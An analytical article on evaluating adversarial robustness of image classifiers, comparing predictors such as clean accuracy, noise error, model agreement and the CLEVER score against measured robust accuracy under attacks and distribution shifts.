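| Network and source of extra training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy, shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16, newer diffusion model | 93.2% | 70.7% | 44.4% |
| WideResNet-70-16, older diffusion model | 88.7% | 66.2% | 42.7% |
| WideResNet-70-16, real photographs | 91.1% | 66.0% | 42.5% |
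| WideResNet-28-10, real photographs | 89.6% | 59.8% | 36.7% |
| PreActResNet-18, none | 83.3% | 43.3% | 25.3% |

The second and third networks differ by 2.4 points in clean accuracy but are almost equally robust on both kinds of image. The fourth has higher clean accuracy than the second but is six points less robust on shifted images.

Across the 20 published CIFAR-10 models in Li and colleagues' main comparison, clean accuracy predicts robust accuracy on shifted images with an R² of 0.73, while robust accuracy on ordinary images predicts it with an R² of 0.97. The relation with clean accuracy is missing in their full collection, which they attribute to some of the models they trained themselves, which had high clean accuracy but poor robustness. How well clean accuracy predicts robustness under shift therefore depends heavily on which models are included.

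How well robust accuracy predicts robustness under shift also depends on which models are included, though less. Li and colleagues excluded models whose clean and robust accuracy added up to less than 110 points, leaving 557. When they raised that threshold, R² fell considerably for several shifts, including noise, fog, frost and contrast. The linear fit is therefore less reliable for choosing between two very good models than the overall figures suggest.

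The link between clean accuracy and accuracy under shift was also weaker from the start for some shifts, including noise, fog, contrast, ImageNet-A and a set of artworks showing the CIFAR-10 classes. One WideResNet-28-10 lost 46 points of robust accuracy under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9. Three other networks trained by the same method did not show this unusually large loss. Networks trained with AutoAugment, a popular method for altering training images, consistently did, and the cause is unknown.

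### How far does the line go?

Li and colleagues extended their fitted lines to a hypothetical model with 100% robust accuracy on ordinary images. Its predicted robust accuracy on shifted images is only 66% for CIFAR-10 and 43% for ImageNet under ℓ∞ attacks, and 71% for CIFAR-10 under ℓ2 attacks. For fog on ImageNet the slope is about 0.1, so a model that scores ten points higher on ordinary photographs is expected to score only about one point higher on foggy ones. Li and colleagues conclude that existing training methods are unlikely to produce high robustness under shift.

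These ceilings assume that the trend stays straight well beyond the best existing model, and that far out they depend heavily on the choice of axes. Li and colleagues fitted their lines to plain percentages. On that scale, a line through the first and last networks in the table above predicts 65% accuracy on shifted images at perfect robust accuracy, close to their 66%. On the probit scale, a line through the same two networks predicts 88% at 99% robust accuracy. Both lines pass within two points of the three networks in between, so we can't tell from these data which is right. The slope is good evidence about the next few points of progress, but I would not put much weight on the 66% ceiling.

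### Predicting without labels

Fitting any of these lines requires labels for the shifted images, but agreement between models may replace those labels, as with clean accuracy. Two models agree on an image if they predict the same class, right or wrong. On unattacked images, agreement often follows nearly the same line as accuracy.

Suppose one pair of models agrees on 70% of ordinary images and 50% of shifted ones, and another pair agrees on 80% and 57%. Plotting agreement on shifted images against agreement on ordinary ones gives a line with a slope of 0.7 and an intercept of 1. A model with 60% accuracy on ordinary images then has a predicted accuracy of 0.7 × 60 + 1 = 43% on shifted ones.

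Li and colleagues measured agreement on adversarial examples instead of clean images. The agreement line had an R² of 0.99 for CIFAR-10.1 and 0.95 for impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. They conclude that the method also works for robust accuracy. That seems likely, but the agreement line must match the accuracy line as well as be straight. Unlabelled images also pose a practical problem, because attacks usually raise the loss on the true label. The attacker would instead have to push the model away from its own answer.

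### From random noise to the nearest error

Accuracy in random noise takes less compute to measure than robust accuracy, and for some classifiers it determines the exact distance to the nearest error. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, by Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, starts with one such case, a classifier with a flat decision boundary.

Suppose an image lies at distance D from the boundary, and noise with standard deviation σ is added to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can change the label, and that part is a normal variable with standard deviation σ. The noisy image crosses the boundary when it exceeds D, so

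error rate in noise = Φ(−D/σ), and therefore D = −σ × Φ⁻¹(error rate in noise).

If a classifier mislabels 1% of noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1, the nearest error is 0.23 from the original. For CIFAR-10, the noisy copies are typically 5.5 away, 24 times as far. Even a small error rate on these distant copies therefore implies an error very close to the original image.

Networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula works for them. For each test image, they found the σ at which the network mislabelled 1% of noisy copies. The formula then predicts that the nearest error is 2.33σ away. They searched for that error with a step-by-step attack. For most images in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distance they found was close to the prediction, whether the network had been trained on clean images or noisy ones.

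The formula's predictions are rougher for single images. In one CIFAR-10 example, a network misclassified 0.21% of an image's noisy copies as frogs at σ = 0.04. The formula predicts that the nearest image classified as a frog is at a distance of 0.115, and the attack found one at 0.159. (The paper's caption gives a prediction of 0.081, which doesn't follow from its formula.) In an ImageNet example, the formula predicts that the nearest error of one class is at about 0.25, and the attack found one at 0.189. But the same photograph had an error of a different class at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

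The comparison has other limits:

- The attack could move an image by at most 1, so the measurements don't test the formula beyond that distance.
- The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network strayed furthest from the line. Its errors were further away than its accuracy in noise predicted.
- Training on noise helps more against noise, and adversarial training helps more against attacks. On CIFAR-10 with speckle noise, a noise-trained network scored 91.1% and the adversarially trained one 81.8%, so a noise test would rank the two the wrong way round.
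- An adversarially trained network for handwritten digits resisted small ℓ∞ changes but scored only 78.2% in Gaussian noise, where an ordinary one scored 96.9%. It had learned to threshold its inputs, which makes its boundary nothing like a flat one.

The formula can also overestimate the distance to the nearest error, making a classifier look more robust than it is. The contrived classifier with narrow bands makes errors on only about 0.1% of noisy inputs, so the formula predicts a distance of 3.1σ. Every input is actually within ε of an error, so if σ equals ε, the prediction is more than three times too large. The isoperimetric inequality guarantees only that at least half of the noisy copies are within the predicted distance of an error. Good accuracy in noise is therefore weak evidence of robustness, although poor accuracy is a bad sign.

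Noise is still a quick and useful check on a new defence. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences, such as JPEG compression, that had disabled gradient-based attacks without making the network more robust. None did better in Gaussian noise than an undefended network.

### Does robustness to one change carry over to another?

Among models with the same training bound, robustness to one norm-bounded attack predicts robustness to another fairly well. Li and colleagues found an R² above 0.7 in every group when they enlarged the bound or switched between the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms. (Hou and Liu's rankings changed with the size of the attack, but their networks had different training bounds.)

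For attacks without such a norm bound, robust accuracy predicted resistance quite well in one case, ReColor, which changes an image's colours. It poorly predicted resistance to StAdv, which moves pixels slightly out of place, and to two attacks that limit a learned measure of visual difference instead of a norm. For CIFAR-10 models with the ℓ∞ bound, R² was close to zero for StAdv and for one of those two attacks.

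A larger network can have higher robust accuracy but do barely better under unfamiliar attacks. With the same training method, going from a WideResNet-28-10 to a WideResNet-106-16 raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 60.9% to 64.8%, but raised average accuracy under the six unfamiliar attacks only from 33.6% to 33.9%. A network trained with hypersphere embedding, which fixes the length of its internal features and weights, had a robust accuracy of only 53.8% but scored 46.2% under the unfamiliar attacks. It ranked 70th in robust accuracy and third in average accuracy across the shifted images and unfamiliar attacks.

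Robustness to accidental changes carries over even less to attacks. CARD-Deck, then the leading method for corrupted images on RobustBench, had 96.5% accuracy on clean images and 83.5% on Li and colleagues' shifted images, but only 1.0% under attack at 8/255.

Adversarial training improves accuracy on some image corruptions and reduces it on others. Ford and colleagues found that it raised average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 76.3% to 80.9%. But it lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% under the strongest loss of contrast and from 76.6% to 44.2% in the thickest fog.

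Taori and colleagues asked whether robustness to synthetic shifts, such as added noise or blur, predicts robustness to natural ones. Because accuracy under both kinds of shift rises with clean accuracy, they measured how far each of 204 ImageNet models exceeded the accuracy that a linear trend predicted from its clean accuracy. Models that beat the trend on synthetic shifts mostly did not beat it on natural ones, and the correlations were weak. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets, which sometimes improved robustness to natural shifts.

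### When robust training leans on the background

Adversarial training may even reduce accuracy under some natural shifts. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) compared 20 adversarially trained ResNets with ordinary ones. On ImageNet-C, the adversarially trained networks lost accuracy roughly in proportion to their lower clean accuracy. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions and places, they lost more than their lower clean accuracy would predict.

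Moayeri and colleagues explain this by arguing that robust training makes a network rely on more features, including spurious ones such as the background. For example, suppose a linear model could put a weight of 1 on a feature of the object, or split it into 0.5 on the object and 0.5 on a background feature that nearly always has the same value. Splitting lowers the ℓ2 norm of the weights from 1 to 0.71, so an ℓ2 attack does 29% less damage. The ℓ1 norm stays at 1, so an ℓ∞ attack does the same damage as before. But if the background feature varies on twice the scale, a weight of 0.5 on it alone can replace the weight of 1 on the object, which halves the damage from an ℓ∞ attack. They prove a general formula for linear regression on Gaussian data, and their simulations show the same pattern.

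I find the ObjectNet result less convincing than the explanation. A less accurate network can lose a disproportionately large share of its accuracy and still lie on the usual linear trend, if that trend doesn't pass through the origin. ObjectNet also changes the object's angle, not just its surroundings.

Tests that swap only the background are more convincing. When Moayeri and colleagues replaced each image's background with one from a random class instead of the same class, an ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy, while one with strong ℓ2 adversarial training lost 18.9%. Nine of the ten ℓ2-trained networks depended on the background more than ordinary networks did, compared with only five of the ten ℓ∞-trained networks. This difference fits the theory.

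### Scores that need no attack

Attacks are slow, and their results depend on how well they search, so several groups have proposed scores that do without them. The best known is CLEVER, which Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built on a simple guarantee. Take the gap between a network's score for its chosen class and its score for another class. If the gap can shrink by at most L per unit of distance, then no change shorter than

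gap / L

can make the second class win. For the three-pixel classifier with weights (1, −2, 2), the score was 0.1 and L is 3 in the ℓ2 norm. The nearest error is therefore 0.033 away, which is why an ℓ2 attack with a bound of 0.03 failed.

For a linear classifier, L is the length of the weight vector, but for a network it is the steepest slope near the image, and nobody can check every point. CLEVER measures the slope at many random points and estimates the maximum using extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs. Weng and colleagues report that, on several ImageNet networks, the scores agreed with the size of the changes that strong attacks needed.

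The guarantee holds for the true L, but CLEVER only estimates it. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, gives the counterexample of a fragile network that first rounds every pixel value to one of 255 levels. The rounding hardly changes the network's output, but it makes the slope zero almost everywhere. CLEVER therefore measures a slope of zero at every random point and rates the network as extremely robust. Replacing each jump between levels with a very steep ramp satisfies the conditions of the theory, but CLEVER still fails in the same way.

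*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), a follow-up by the score's developers, replies that CLEVER uses a network's raw scores, which avoids one common cause of vanishing gradients, and that the many random points it samples are likely to reach beyond a small flat region. It also adds a separate way to handle rounding steps. These measures deal with the known tricks, but the user has to know that a trick is present. Weng and colleagues had also cited the better scores of networks with defensive distillation as evidence for CLEVER, but the follow-up lists defensive distillation among the defences that work by making gradients vanish.

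A newer measure has a similar weakness. In *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate how strongly a network's predicted probabilities react to the most harmful tiny change in its input. They report that this sensitivity correlates strongly with vulnerability to attacks, and they propose it as a complement to testing with attacks. However, it depends on the network's confidence as well as on the position of the decision boundary. With two classes, doubling both raw scores changes no label and leaves robust accuracy unchanged, but for an image whose raw scores initially differ by 5, it makes the measured sensitivity about 37 times smaller.

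Tracking an attack step by step doesn't replace measuring its final result either. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded every step of attacks on a small network that classifies pictures of clothing.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust, ε = 0.1 | Robust, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

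The loss rose similarly for both adversarially trained networks, ending at 0.39 and 0.44. These curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the networks' accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, so the curves fit the accuracies at that bound quite well. Durgule concludes that loss curves are a poor measure of robustness, but does so by comparing these curves with the networks' 60-point accuracy gap at ε = 0.2.

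At the start of the attack, the more robust network had less stable gradients, contrary to what one might expect. Successive gradients had an average cosine of 0.20 for this network, which was trained at 0.2, and 0.76 for the one trained at 0.1. The experiment covers only one small network design and one type of attack.

### Why weak attacks make a predictor look better

All these predictors have to be checked against measured robust accuracy, and a weak attack biases the check. If an attack never succeeded, every model's measured robust accuracy would equal its clean accuracy, so clean accuracy would predict it perfectly.

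Suppose one network has 90% clean and 40% robust accuracy, and another has 80% and 60%. An attack that finds only a quarter of the additional errors it could cause leaves the first at 77.5% and the second at 75%. The first network then appears more robust, in line with its higher clean accuracy, although the second is actually more robust.

Real attacks can have the same effect. Li and colleagues ran the usual step-by-step attack and AutoAttack on five CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. Compared with AutoAttack, the step-by-step attack overstated robust accuracy by 3.0 to 3.4 points for four networks and by 6.3 points for the fifth, which had the highest clean accuracy, 87.5%. That network's robust accuracy was 3.9 points higher than that of a network with 84.6% clean accuracy under the step-by-step attack, but only 0.7 points higher under AutoAttack.

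The errors can be far larger for defences that don't work. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) reports that the published robust accuracy was more than 30 points too high for eight of the defences that Croce and Hein retested. A predictor that matched those published figures would have been wrong by the same amount.

Flat regions inflate gradient-based scores and also stop gradient-based attacks, so a fragile network can appear robust on both. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026), for example, reports that its spectral robustness score correlates with errors under a one-step attack and the usual multi-step attack. Both attacks follow gradients, so a stricter test would add one that doesn't, such as Square Attack.
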